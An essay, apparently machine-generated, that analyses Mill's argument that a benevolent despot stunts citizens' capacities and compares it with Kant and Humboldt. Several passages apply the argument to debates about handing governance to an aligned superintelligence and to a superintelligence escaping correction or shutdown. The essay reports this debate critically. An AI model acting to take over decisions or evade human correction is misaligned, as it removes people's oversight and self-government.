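# The argument that even a good despot stunts the capacities of the governed

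## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) wrote the best-known reply to an old saying in British politics that despotism would be the best form of government if a country could be sure of getting a good despot. In the third chapter of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he called the saying a "radical and most pernicious misconception" of what good government is. Parliament had recently been debating its own reform, and the working classes had no direct share in government.

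The claim is that people who have no share in governing themselves stop developing the abilities to judge, to act, and to care about shared interests, all of which governing requires. A wise and kind ruler does not prevent this, because the harm comes from the people having no part in government.

Mill makes a causal claim, that exclusion stunts people, and a value claim, that the stunting is bad enough to outweigh honest courts and light taxes. He could move quickly from the first to the second because he counted the improvement of the people as the principal element of good government. Someone who thinks governments exist to keep the peace and mend the roads might accept the first claim but not think the stunting matters much.

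A good despot is an absolute ruler who is wise, well informed and concerned only for the good of the governed. "Despot" is a neutral term here for a ruler whose will is law, with nobody else having a lawful say. Mill supposes that this ruler makes good laws, reforms bad ones, appoints the best people, and runs the courts and taxes as well as the country's condition allows. He points out that this would take an all-seeing monarch, not merely a good one, but grants it anyway. Mill limited the claim to countries "at all advanced in civilisation" and thought that peoples unready for freedom might need a largely despotic government, an exception that could easily be used to justify imperial rule.

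### Three objections to despotism

Most people object to dictatorship because dictators abuse their power or because nobody gave them the right to it. Both are good objections, and it helps to distinguish them from Mill's.

The misrule objection is the worry that a despot may be bad, turn bad, or die and leave the throne to someone worse, and that nobody could then do anything about it. Mill shared this worry but gave it only a parenthesis, in which he reckons that for every despot who now and then reforms an abuse, ninety-nine create them. The objection dominates current writing about powerful AI. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post by an AI safety researcher, credits the survival of the United States to its checks and balances, since not all its presidents have been saints or geniuses. Another post, *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, warns that whoever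 controls artificial superintelligence (ASI) could defeat all opposition and rule as a dictator. But it adds that the real goal is a truly good form of government, whatever that turns out to be, rather than liberal democracy itself. Someone who holds only the misrule objection has no objection to a despot who is guaranteed to be good.

The consent objection is that ruling people without their authority wrongs them, however well things turn out. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, collects several versions of it. The philosopher David Estlund describes an "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of inferring a right to command from knowing better. A doctor may know more than you do about your diet, but that doesn't give them the right to control what you eat. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that you are unfree if someone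 has the power to interfere in your choices as they please, even if they never use it. This is strictly an objection to control rather than to lack of consent, but it too condemns the arrangement whatever its results. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies it to a benevolent superintelligence and concludes that "the pets of kind owners are still pets". Mill hints at the same objection when he remarks that under an indulgent despot people enjoy their liberties only "on sufferance".

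Mill's main complaint, the stunting objection, is about what despotism does to the people governed. Two imaginary cases distinguish it from the consent objection. Suppose a nation votes, freely and unanimously, to hand all public decisions to a wise ruler, and keeps the right to take them back but never uses it. The consent objection is then much weaker, but the stunting objection is as strong as before, because the citizens are just as idle as if a conqueror had imposed the ruler on them. Now suppose that people under a usurper somehow become as informed, active and public-spirited as any free citizens. Mill's argument gives no reason to object to this usurper, though Estlund's and Pettit's arguments still do.

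A detailed case against rule by AI can leave out the stunting objection. Rost assesses a superintelligent authority on six dimensions, including legitimacy, accountability and whether people could correct it or shut it down, and finds structural failures on four. Rost mentions effects on human agency and development as a plausible further dimension, but sets them aside to concentrate on the conditions people already expect unelected bodies such as central banks to meet.

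The argument assumes a good ruler for two reasons. If the ruler is cruel or foolish, misrule is already a sufficient objection, and a theory of stunted faculties is unnecessary. A bad ruler also makes the cause of the damage hard to identify, because people under a brutal regime may be timid from fear of the police and ignorant because of censorship. If the ruler is neither cruel nor incompetent, any remaining damage must come from excluding people from government. But actual despots have seldom been anything like Mill's, so evidence from actual despotisms bears on the argument only indirectly.

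### Capacities, justifications and political efficacy

The capacities Mill thinks a good despot stunts are intellectual, practical and moral. Owners who manage their own block of flats can use all three in dealing with a leaking roof.

Intellectual capacity is the ability to judge a shared question. One of the owners uses it when comparing two roofers' quotations and noticing that the cheaper one leaves out the scaffolding. Practical capacity is the ability to act on the question, which here means calling a meeting, persuading the neighbour who refuses to pay, and chasing the roofer when the work stops. Moral capacity is the ability to care about shared interests and act on them. The ground-floor owner, whose ceiling is dry, shows it by voting to pay anyway.

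If an excellent managing agent takes over for thirty years, the roof stays sound, but Mill predicts that the owners will come to know little about the building, be unable to organise anything in it, and stop caring about flats other than their own. The prediction concerns public matters. Mill allowed that a despot's subjects would still use their wits in private business and that a few would pursue science. Mill's everyday English examples are jury service and minor parish offices, which fell to the lower middle class. He thought that even these made a person very different from someone who had only ever "sold goods over a counter" or copied papers. Mill also writes "faculties" for capacities and "active" for practical, and the words are interchangeable here.

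The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* attributes two justifications of self-government to Mill. The protective justification values self-government because it guards people against misrule. For example, a councillor has reason to fill a street's potholes if its residents can vote the councillor out. The encyclopedia gives the example of African Americans, who secured many more benefits from the state after they regained the right to vote in 1965. The developmental justification values self-government because taking part improves the people who do it. A resident who spends two years on the roads committee learns to read a budget and understands why the next street's drains have to come first. She gains this even if the potholes would have been filled anyway.

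Mill uses both the protective and the developmental justifications. He judges a government by how well it manages affairs with the faculties people already have, and by whether it improves or worsens those faculties. He uses the example of a good despot to separate the two. By granting that the ruler is good, Mill sets aside the protective justification for as long as the ruler stays good, so his case rests more or less entirely on the developmental one.

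The separation is not perfect, because Mill also holds that people are safe from harm by others only so far as they can protect themselves, and do. Stunted citizens are therefore easier to misrule later. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) gives a modern version of this idea, describing a democracy whose citizens can no longer understand, criticise or replace their representatives as democratic "only in name".

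Developmental reasoning also appears in cases without a despot. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) raises the concern that citizens who let chatbots form their opinions may reason less well on their own, and that a consensus produced by software, without people deliberating, would lack the civic learning that makes agreement worth having. Such claims assume an educative effect, which is a change in a person's knowledge, skill or public concern caused by taking part in decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that arguments of this type depend on whether causal theories about how institutions affect people are true. They can therefore be tested against evidence, which is mostly not true of the consent objection.

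Much of that evidence measures political efficacy, a person's belief that political action can make a difference. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, divides it into two parts. Internal efficacy is the sense that you can understand politics and take part in it, for example by following a council debate about the budget and asking a sensible question. External efficacy is the sense of having a say in what the government does, for example that a letter to the council might change something. A person can have one without the other, like a retired town clerk who understands the budget but is sure that nobody will read the letter. Across 22 OECD countries in 2018, an average of 35% of people reported feeling confident about participating in politics.

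Efficacy is a belief, not an ability, and many people are wrongly sure that they understand politics. Researchers measure it in surveys because it is easy to ask about, but a rise in efficacy is at best a partial sign that a capacity has grown.

The last term is superintelligence. Sparrow quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in nearly every field that matters to them. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) define it slightly more strictly, as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. A superintelligence would also plan bus routes better than the best transport engineer and diagnose illness better than the best doctor. Nobody has built one. Both definitions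 cover only ability, and a superintelligence could care nothing for people. It could therefore be a good despot only if its makers also got its aims right, a problem AI researchers call alignment.

### Why the hypothesis has become a practical question

Mill assumed an all-seeing ruler for the sake of argument, and some writers now propose to build something close to one. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that AI systems should take most high-stakes decisions once they are aligned, coherent and well tested, because they could be wiser, more virtuous and faster than people. (Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought.) Such a transfer is usually called a "handoff" or "handover". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that many people in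 San Francisco's AI circles regard it as one of the better outcomes available, and quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose a direction for itself and humanity, provided people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. The idea is contested even within those circles. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, judges that most AI companies know how unwanted a handover is and have no better plan. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has denied that he or the company supports one, but Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, does not accept the denial. A commenter under *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* revived the old saying in nearly its old form, asking why anyone with a benevolent and superintelligent overlord would want to tie it down with rules when they could let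 it do what is best every time.

### Where the positions part

Defenders of democracy as protection, Confucian advocates of rule by the ablest, believers in temporary guardianship and supporters of an AI handoff all reject or limit Mill's argument, but at different points. Five questions divide them. Mill needs a favourable answer to nearly all of them, so one unfavourable answer is often enough for an opponent.

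1. Does taking part build capacities? Councillors and members of workplace committees may well know more and care more about common affairs than other people do. The dispute is over whether the work made them that way, or whether people who already knew and cared were the ones who came forward.

2. Does exclusion stunt capacities? This does not follow from a yes to the question about taking part. Piano lessons make pianists, but a person who never has a lesson is not damaged by the lack. Mill's claim is stronger than that. People without a public role fail to develop powers they would otherwise have had, and a nation that once governed itself goes backwards.

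3. Can small arenas substitute for a share in ruling the state? If a parish council, a housing cooperative or a trade union branch trains people well enough, a despot could leave those alone and keep everything else. Mill thought even the smallest public function useful, and still held that in the end nothing less than a share in sovereign power for everyone would do.

4. Does the nature of the ruler matter? Mill had in mind a king with twenty-four hours in the day, whose subjects could hardly hope that a suggestion of theirs would reach the people in charge. A superintelligence might hear every suggestion, and might even set out to teach. Parts of the argument could fail for a ruler like that, and other parts could apply with more force.

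5. Is a capacity that nobody needs worth keeping? Few people today can shoe a horse, and hardly anyone minds. Political judgement may be like that, a skill for a job that something else now does better. Or it may be more like the ability to hold a conversation, which most people would want to keep even if a machine could do all their talking for them. Someone who takes the horseshoe view can grant Mill every claim about stunting and still welcome the despot.

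## Mill's case against the good despot

The reply Mill gives in his third chapter depends on a way of judging governments that he works out in the second.

### Two tests of a government

Mill calls a government's management of affairs its "action upon things" and its effect on people's faculties its "action upon men". Turner (2020), in *The Arguments of On Liberty*, calls these Mill's organizational and educative aims, and stresses that Mill put the educative aim first.

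Mill illustrates his reason for that order with the courts. Good rules of procedure achieve nothing if witnesses usually lie and judges take bribes. The rules are machinery, and the people's honesty and intelligence power it. A government that improves its people therefore tends to improve everything else it does, and Mill would forgive it almost any other fault that was compatible with progress.

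Mill also held that the best way to run courts and taxes is much the same in a free country and in an absolute monarchy, though an absolute monarchy is less likely to adopt it. He can therefore grant that a good despot would run the administration perfectly and still expect him to stunt the capacities of the governed.

In the second chapter, Mill says that political institutions can do nothing better for the improvement of the people than to do their ordinary work well. An effective police force frees people from anxiety and lets them turn their minds to other things, and a fair tax system teaches fairness by example. By that account, a good despot educates his subjects every day, which is a problem for Mill's argument in the third chapter. Mill must believe that the subjects lose more by having no part in government than they gain from this education, but he never compares the two.

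### The argument step by step

Mill doesn't number his steps. Put in order, they come to nine premises and a conclusion.

1. A good despot would run public affairs as well as the state of the country allows.
2. Under any despot, the people have no power over public decisions.
3. Most people think hard about a subject only when their thinking can have some practical effect.
4. People come to care about shared interests by doing things for them, and care less when there is nothing for them to do.
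5. People stop trying when they are certain that trying is useless.
6. Taking part in public business, even in a small way, exercises people's capacities to judge, to act and to care about shared interests.
7. Nothing else in most people's lives under a despot exercises those capacities well enough to make up for the lack.
8. A despot cannot give people enough freedom to prevent the damage and still remain a despot.
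9. What a government makes of its people matters more than how well it manages their affairs.

Mill concludes that in a country advanced enough to govern itself, even a good despot stunts the capacities of most people, so his rule is worse than a government in which everyone has a share.

Mill grants premise 1 for the sake of argument, and premise 2 follows from the meaning of "despot". Premises 3 to 7 are empirical claims about how people behave, which evidence from history or psychology could refute. Premise 8 is partly a point about words and partly a prediction. Premise 9 is a value judgement, though Mill gives some factual reasons for it.

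Mill treats an empirical claim as a conceptual one when he describes the despot's subjects as "mentally passive" and says that their passivity is "implied in the very idea of absolute power". Absolute power implies only that the subjects don't make the decisions. Prisoners have no say in the rules of the prison, but some of them think about those rules a great deal. To conclude that people who have no say become mentally passive, Mill needs premises 3, 4 and 5, which could be false.

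### How having no say wears people down

Mill argues that people will not bother to think when their thoughts can have no outward effect, or train for a post they have no chance of holding. He allows for exceptions, but only "a few minds in a generation". He thinks the public would know about as much about government as someone who has never used a tool knows about carpentry.

The comparison with tools implies a second reason, which Mill gives later in the chapter. People find out which of their ideas are wrong by acting on them, just as anyone who hangs a door does, and people who never act on their political ideas never get that correction.

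Premise 3 is too strong as a general rule about motivation. Football supporters study tactics they have no chance of changing. In his first chapter, Mill describes a century when reforming monarchs held nearly every throne in Europe. The active minds among the French nobility were then full of ideas that would soon do them great harm, though they lived under an absolute king. Mill can answer that these nobles were few and that his premise concerns most people.

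A more awkward problem is that one vote among millions almost never decides anything, so a voter has about as little practical reason to study tariffs as the despot's subject has. Mill partly avoids this problem because the government he recommends requires every citizen to carry out some public function in person, at least occasionally. But then a democracy whose citizens only vote also fails on premise 3, and many democracies are like that.

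Premise 4 is about feeling. "The food of feeling is action," Mill writes, and even affection within a family depends on what its members do for each other. He argues that people who are given nothing to do for their country will not care for it. Similarly, people who have dug a community garden usually care more about what happens to it than people who walk past it. Leslie Stephen, a Victorian critic of Mill, made a similar point about beliefs in *Politics and Ethics*, a chapter on *On Liberty*. He argued that beliefs stay vivid because people act on them, not because other people contradict them, as Mill had suggested.

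But Mill is wrong to add that leaving things to the government is "synonymous with caring nothing about them". A patient who leaves the operation to the surgeon cares a great deal about it. Stephen argues more generally that even the wisest person takes nine-tenths of their beliefs on trust, and that it is reasonable to trust an authority that invites constant examination of its credentials. But somebody has to be able to examine them, and if premise 3 is right, the despot's subjects are losing that ability. So Stephen's point refutes the remark about not caring but leaves most of Mill's argument intact.

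Premise 5 explains why the despot need not forbid anything. Mill thought that "the certainty of its impotence" holds effort back even more effectively than active discouragement. Suppose a villager can see that a new road will flood every winter. Nobody would punish him for pointing it out, but he keeps quiet because he thinks he has no influence over roads. The weak point is that a good despot would want to know about the flooding. If he could hear from the villager and change the route, speaking up would no longer be useless. Mill's king has too many villages and too little time for that, so premise 5 depends on the ruler's limits as well as on his absolute power.

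Mill adds that a good despot will probably interfere more than a bad one. A bad despot may leave people alone once he has paid for his own pleasures, but a good one insists on making them do their own business better than they know how. Mill's example is Jean-Baptiste Colbert, Louis XIV's minister, whose regulations tied the main French manufactures to fixed processes. Effort then becomes useless in the workshop as well as in politics. This is partly why Mill thought a good despotism does more harm than a bad one in an advanced country. He blamed the mild rule of Augustus for leaving the Romans without the spirit to rebel against his successor Tiberius.

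Mill's main argument doesn't need the claim that good despots stunt people more than bad ones do. They might stunt people less than bad despots, and still more than free governments do. The Roman evidence is also thin. The generation that let Augustus take power had grown up in a republic, and whatever public life had taught them did not save it. Exhaustion after the civil wars and the army's presence could explain why Romans put up with Tiberius. Colbert shows what a confident ruler does, which may not be what a wise one would do. If people's development is part of their good, a ruler who cared only for their good would leave them some things to do for themselves.

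### What public duties teach, and what else might teach it

The argument depends on premise 6, that taking part teaches people something, because otherwise keeping them out would not deprive them of anything. Mill says a juror or parish officer has to "weigh interests not his own" and settle conflicting claims by some rule other than his private preferences. He usually does this beside people with more practice, who have to give him reasons. Mill thought most people's ordinary work teaches none of this, because it is routine and they do it to meet their daily wants.

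His most ambitious example is Athens, where ordinary citizens sat in the popular courts and voted in the assembly. Mill believed that this raised the average Athenian's intellect far above that of any other mass of people, ancient or modern, and he cited the quality of the great orators' speeches to them as proof. The speeches are weak proof because those that survive are the ones later generations thought worth copying, and they are better evidence of the speakers' abilities than of the listeners'. Athens also had slaves, so some citizens' leisure may explain part of their learning. Researchers have since tested the claim on modern jurors, which gives better evidence.

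On premise 7, Mill expected that under a good despot, private business would exercise people's minds only "within a certain narrow range of ideas", and only a few people would pursue science. Officials would learn their trade, and the state might organise its best talent for war. Religion would remain, but he expected it to shrink to each person's concern for their own salvation.

Mill leaves out many private activities that develop people's capacities. A grain merchant judges harvests and prices in several countries and has to persuade lenders and captains. Members of a hospital charity, a scientific society or an amateur orchestra have to share costs, settle quarrels and live with decisions they voted against. Mill says that without public duties a neighbour is "only a rival", because neighbours never undertake anything together. But members of an orchestra do so every week, and a good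 despot has no reason to ban orchestras. Great art is also possible under a despot. Virgil, Horace and Livy wrote under Augustus, although all three were born before he took power, so Mill could say that the republic had formed them.

The damage this does to the argument depends on what "capacities" means. If it means judgement, initiative and fellow feeling in general, premise 7 is probably false. If it means only the ability to judge and act on public questions, premise 7 is much more plausible, because people don't learn about questions such as the price of bread by playing in an orchestra. But on that narrow reading, the despot's subjects might be lively, competent and sociable people who know little about government, and Mill's picture of them as a flock of sheep nibbling grass side by side would be a caricature.

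Mill's case is stronger for moral capacities. The members of an orchestra have chosen each other and want roughly the same thing, but a juror has to be fair to strangers, and private life gives much less practice at that.

### The active and the passive character

Mill also treats the question as a choice between an active type of character, which struggles against evils and tries to change circumstances, and a passive type, which puts up with them. He admits that moralists, and people generally, prefer the passive type, partly because passive neighbours are convenient. But he thinks that all improvement comes from people who are not content, and that an energetic person can learn patience more easily than a passive one can learn energy. Rulers who answer to nobody need their subjects to be quiet, so the rule of one person or a few favours the passive type.

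Moral character is the hard part of Mill's case, because a contented person who strives for nothing seems harmless. Mill replies that most people who seem contented are actually discontented and lazy. He argues that people who want what others have but make no effort to get it become envious, while people busy improving their own lives wish others well. The truly contented, he says, are usually people who have tested their strength and learned what is not worth the trouble.

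All of this may be true, but it is equally plausible that competition makes people envious. Mill also concedes that the energy he admires in England and the United States goes mostly into "very secondary objects", such as physical comfort and displays of wealth. People can therefore be active without being public-spirited, and a despot could presumably rule a nation that puts its energy into business.

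Mill uses national stereotypes to show that passivity breeds envy. He claims that "Orientals" are the most envious people in the world, followed by southern Europeans. He says that the Spaniards hounded their great men, and that despotism and Catholicism taught the French to submit. His evidence about "Orientals" is a general impression of Eastern tales and moralists and the belief in the evil eye. In the second chapter he adds that China and Egypt came to a permanent halt under paternal rule. These judgements are prejudiced, and they don't help his argument much. If Catholicism helped make the French submissive, despotism explains less of their submissiveness.

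Scholars disagree about how deep the stereotypes go. Lederman (2021), in *Representative Democracy and Colonial Inspirations*, reports Marwah's view that Mill had no fixed ranking of civilisations. On this reading, Mill judged a population by how far it had learned to care about public affairs, and the English poor could also fall short. Lederman replies that Mill made this capacity depend largely on education and reason, and regarded many English workers as semi-barbarians whose power needed limits.

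Either reading leaves Mill with a problem of circularity. If exclusion makes people ignorant of public affairs and indifferent to them, their ignorance and indifference are a poor reason to keep excluding them. The same problem affects his exception for peoples he considered unready for freedom.

Most of the premises survive without the stereotypes. Premises 3, 4 and 5 are about human beings in general, and premise 8 is about what a despot can consistently do. But Mill loses most of his historical evidence that whole nations decline or stand still because they have no share in government. He keeps a better set of comparisons between free and unfree states of the same period, such as the Greek cities and the Persian provinces, or Switzerland, Holland and England and their monarchical neighbours. Mill uses these to show that free states were more prosperous and just, but this doesn't show that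 their citizens had stronger minds. The states also differed in trade and geography. Among the reforming monarchs of the eighteenth century, Mill names Frederick the Great of Prussia and Joseph II of Austria, who are about the closest thing to good despots in his book, but he never asks what became of their subjects' capacities.

### The despot who allows a free press

The obvious reply to Mill is that a good despot would interfere little with his subjects. In a passage that Ayshford (2022) quotes, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argues that a despot who leaves his subjects a wide area of liberty "meets with Mill's specification", even though he may be unjust.

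Mill considers a despot who allows free newspapers, lets towns manage their own affairs, and even consults elected councils, but keeps taxation and the final word on every law for himself. Mill agrees that this would remove a considerable part of the harm, because political ability could then grow. But the people would now have opinions of their own, and sooner or later a majority would oppose something the despot wanted. If he habitually yields, he has become a constitutional king, different from other heads of government only in that nobody can remove him. If he refuses, he must either crush the opposition, which brings back the harm, or live in permanent conflict with his people, which Mill thinks he is bound to lose.

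Berlin's despot therefore fails Mill's test, at least in *Considerations*, where Mill objects to more than interference. Still, the dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a ruler could yield on some questions and refuse on others for a very long time. He could also persuade people, particularly if he was usually right. Mill predicts that the conflict can end in only one way, but he offers no cases to support this.

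Mill may have supplied a counterexample to his own argument. In the second chapter, he ranks the ancient Jews with the Greeks as the most progressive peoples of antiquity, although the Jews lived under an absolute monarchy. He credits the Prophets, whose sacred standing let them denounce kings and priests, and he largely accepts a comparison between them and a free press. Mill could say that kings who had to tolerate such criticism weren't absolute in practice, but that would leave a wide middle ground between the despot and the constitutional king.

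The dilemma also proves something narrower than premise 8. Mill grants that people develop under the despot who holds back, but argues that the arrangement won't last, because developed people will want to govern themselves. Likewise, he says that a despot who really educated his people would have the best possible excuse for his power, but would be teaching them to demand it from him. Mill points out that Jesuits had taught the leaders of eighteenth-century French philosophy. He therefore accepts that a despotism can avoid stunting people if it is on the way to ending. He was willing to excuse a temporary dictator who, like Solon in Athens, used all his power to remove the obstacles to freedom.

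### Why improvement should count for more than good management

Someone could accept all this and still prefer the despot, thinking that honest courts and full granaries are worth some dullness in the population. Mill needs premise 9 to answer this objection, and his main reason for it is that the machinery of government works well only when the people are honest and able. But he grants in premise 1 that the good despot's government works well anyway. In that case, this reason for putting people's qualities first applies only to the officials the despot needs.

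Mill's fallback argument is that good government given to people "in spite of themselves" would not last. That is probably true, but it concerns what happens after the good despot, and he had agreed to assume that the despot was good and that the difficulties of the job were solved.

The remaining idea is that developed faculties are part of a good life, whether or not the state has any use for them. Mill barely defends this in *Considerations*, but he had defended it two years earlier in *On Liberty*, drawing heavily on the Prussian writer Wilhelm von Humboldt. Turner argues that *On Liberty* defends free discussion and varied ways of living on the same educative grounds.

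## Kant, Humboldt and Constant on self-development and paternal government

Like Humboldt, the Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) and the Swiss-born French politician Benjamin Constant (1767–1830) objected even to a kind and capable ruler before Mill did. Kant did so in the 1790s and Constant in a lecture of 1819. Of the two, only Constant gave a reason close to Mill's.

### Kant on guardians

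In *An Answer to the Question: "What Is Enlightenment?"* (1784), Kant defined immaturity as the inability to use your own understanding without someone else's guidance. He called it self-incurred when the person has enough intelligence but lacks the courage to use it. He thought immaturity was comfortable, because people who can pay can rely on a book instead of their own understanding and let a doctor decide what they eat. Guardians reinforce the habit by keeping people in leading-strings, the straps that held up toddlers, and warning them that it is dangerous to walk alone. Kant thought the danger was small, because people would learn to walk after a few falls.

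Kant argues that guardianship stunts people. After long enough, a person really can't use their own understanding, because nobody ever let them try. (This fits poorly with "self-incurred", since it is hard to blame people for failing at something their guardians kept them from attempting.) But Kant's guardians are pastors and doctors as much as rulers, and his cure is the freedom to put your opinions before the reading public, which he called the public use of reason. It has nothing to do with voting. An officer on duty has to obey an order he thinks foolish, but he may publish an essay on the army's mistakes. A citizen has to pay a tax but may write that it is unjust.

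Kant also held that a people could not bind itself, even for a single lifetime, to a religious constitution that nobody may publicly question. He called such an agreement a crime against human nature, whose destiny is to progress. So he thought that people could wrong themselves and their descendants by giving up the chance to develop. But his rule protects open criticism, and a nation that voted to let a wise ruler decide everything, and went on arguing about his decisions in print, would not obviously break it.

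### Paternal government as a wrong

Nine years later, in *Theory and Practice* (1793), Kant imagined a government founded on benevolence, like a father's towards his children. Its subjects would have to wait passively for the head of state to decide how they ought to be happy. He called this the greatest despotism conceivable. The passage resembles the objection Mill made in 1861.

Kant, by contrast, starts from right, which he defines as the restriction of each person's freedom so that it fits with everyone else's under a general law. People disagree about what happiness is, so nobody can base a general law on it. A ruler who makes people live by his idea of their happiness therefore takes away a freedom that belongs to them as human beings, even if their faculties never weaken. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2004) likewise explains that, in this passage, Kant rejects even benevolent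 paternalism because government exists to protect people's freedom to choose and pursue their own ends.

Kant's rules about voting confirm that he wasn't worried about stunting here. He gives the vote only to adult men who are their own masters and have some property, which can include a skill. A wig-maker may vote because he sells a product, but a barber may not, because he sells only his labour. Servants and shop assistants can't vote either. Kant admits that the line is hard to draw, but he never asks what a life without a vote does to the barber, which for Mill would be the main question. Kant also denies subjects the right to resist a ruler who turns tyrannical. They keep only "freedom of the pen", which he defends partly on the ground that a ruler who silences his subjects won't learn about his own mistakes. That reason doesn't apply to Mill's all-seeing despot, who makes no mistakes.

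An absolute monarch could therefore meet most of the demands of *Theory and Practice* by making only laws to which the whole people could have agreed and leaving his subjects to look for happiness in their own way. Kant used the word "despotism" in more than one sense, which causes part of the confusion. The Kant Lexicon's *Despotism* distinguishes paternalism from a second sense, found in *Perpetual Peace* and elsewhere, in which the same person both makes the laws and carries them out. Mill's good despot is always a despot in this second sense, but he is one in the paternalist sense of *Theory and Practice* only if he manages his subjects' happiness for them.

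One remark near the end of *Theory and Practice* comes close to Mill's argument. Kant says that a constitution of long standing gets people used to judging their rights and happiness by the peaceful state of things around them, until they prefer passivity to the risk of seeking something better. But he says this of every constitution that lasts long enough, whatever its faults. If he is right, a long-lived parliamentary system would also make people passive, and Mill couldn't blame that passivity on despotism.

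### Kant's paradox about Frederick the Great

Kant was a subject of Frederick the Great, and in his essay on enlightenment he argued that living under an absolute king had been good for people's minds.

Kant summed up Frederick's policy as "Argue as much as you like and about whatever you like, but obey!" He thought that only an enlightened ruler with a large, disciplined army to keep order could say this, and that a republic wouldn't dare. He called the resulting pattern strange and unexpected. In his view, a high degree of civil freedom seems good for a people's intellectual freedom but puts up barriers it can't get over, while a lower degree gives the mind room to expand as far as it can. Kant compared free thought to a seed growing inside a hard shell. He thought it would in time make people more able to act freely, and eventually change the principles of the government itself.

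Kant doesn't explain why the rulers of a republic would be more nervous about public argument. The most likely reason is that a successful argument can bring down the government in a republic, so they have more to fear from it. Frederick could ignore a pamphlet, so he had no need to ban it.

Kant's paradox is a problem for Mill's premise that most people think hard only about what they can affect. On Kant's account, Frederick's subjects could argue freely because their arguments had no immediate effect. If that is right, separating argument from power protects the mind, and giving everyone a share in power might do it some harm.

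Kant and Mill are closer than this suggests. Kant expects free argument to change the government eventually, much as Mill does when a despot allows a free press. They disagree mainly about whether arguing without political power is enough to train the mind in the meantime.

Kant's claim also covers only one of Mill's three capacities, the ability to judge, and mainly in people who read and write for a public. Kant does not explain in the essay how a villager who publishes nothing would learn from Frederick's policy to organise his neighbours or care about the next village.

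### Humboldt's ideal and the harms of being looked after

Kant's evidence came from one reign, that of Frederick, who died in 1786. In 1792 Wilhelm von Humboldt sent a manuscript on the limits of the state to Berlin, where one censor refused to pass it and the other passed it but feared trouble. This account comes from the editor's introduction to the first full edition, *Ideen zu einem Versuch, die Gränzen der Wirksamkeit des Staats zu bestimmen* (1851), known in English as *The Limits of State Action*. By early 1793 Humboldt had found a publisher elsewhere, but he had come to doubt parts of the book and postponed publication indefinitely.

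Humboldt wrote *The Limits of State Action* at twenty-four, in about three months, at the request of Karl Theodor von Dalberg, who was in line to rule the archbishopric of Mainz. Its editor says Humboldt wanted to convince Dalberg that the craze for governing was ruinous. Dalberg went through the manuscript with him section by section, disagreed, and published a reply.

Humboldt starts from the view, stated in the second chapter, *Of the Individual Man*, that the true end of man is the fullest and most harmonious development of his powers into a consistent whole. This self-formation, usually called *Bildung* in German, requires freedom. It also requires a variety of situations, because even a free person develops poorly if everything around them is the same.

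Variety matters because a person can do only one kind of thing at a time and so tends to become lopsided. Humboldt thought people could correct this partly by combining what they had done at different times of life, and partly by mixing with people unlike themselves. A carpenter and a violinist who are close friends can each pick up something they never had time to develop alone. They have to be similar enough to understand each other and different enough to admire each other.

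The third chapter of *The Sphere and Duties of Government*, the English translation of 1854, applies this ideal to what Humboldt calls positive welfare. He means everything a state does to make people better off, beyond protecting them from each other and from foreign enemies. His examples include poor laws, the encouragement of farming and trade, and relief after natural disasters. He thought all of it did harm, however wise the government.

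Humboldt's first objection to state care is that it makes people uniform. Governments want calm, which is easiest to get when people are alike, and a single set of rules for very different people makes them more alike. State care also weakens people's energy. They develop their minds by finding their own way through difficulties, and even a state that only gives advice teaches them to wait for it. Humboldt adds that people feel most attached to what they do, so that a labourer who tends a garden is perhaps more truly its owner than the idler who enjoys it. Mill makes nearly the same point when he says that action feeds feeling.

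Humboldt expected morals to suffer too. Someone who lives under constant direction thinks they have done enough when they follow it, blames the state when things go wrong, and counts every regulation they dodge as a gain. They also stop helping their neighbours because they expect the state to do it, and Humboldt thought this coldness would spread to marriages and families. As evidence, he said that members of the classes a government oppresses or overlooks stick together most closely.

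That last observation is plausible, but a shared enemy could explain it as well as the lack of state help does. Humboldt offers little other evidence. He says he has followed the effects of interference to their furthest consequences, setting aside what happens in practice, and he leaves the historical inquiry to others. State help could also have the opposite effect. For example, a widow with a small pension may have more time to help her neighbours than one who has to take in washing.

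Humboldt's career is another such case. In his summary of the chapter on education, in the 1854 edition, he treats national education as harmful to variety and outside the state's business. But in 1809 and 1810 he ran the education section of the Prussian interior ministry, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm von Humboldt* credits him with a radical reform of the whole system, from elementary schools to the university, based on free and universal education. He still had some of his old suspicions, since he wanted the new University of Berlin to own land so that it would be independent of the state. But he evidently came to think that a state, in this case an absolute monarchy, could help people to develop.

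### Why a despot who governs little escapes Humboldt

Humboldt writes that a constitution has to settle who governs and how far the government's business extends. He calls the second the real purpose and the first only a means to it. He thinks a people breaking its chains is a fine sight, but that a prince freeing his people because he sees it as his duty is a finer one.

A king who keeps order, defends the borders and otherwise leaves everyone alone meets all of Humboldt's demands, even if nobody else has a say in government. So does the despot Isaiah Berlin described, who may be unjust but allows his subjects wide liberty. A democracy that provides poor relief and state schools does not meet them, and Humboldt doubted that voting could justify such measures, because he thought they would need the consent of every individual, which neither representatives nor a majority can give.

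In practice, absolute rulers who meant well seldom left people alone. A commentary published by Liberty Fund (2021) suggests that Humboldt was criticizing enlightened despotism, which already reached into almost every part of life. If Mill is right that a good despot interferes more than a bad one, Humboldt's list of harms applies to most good despots. But it applies because they habitually interfere, and a despot persuaded by Humboldt could stop interfering and keep the throne.

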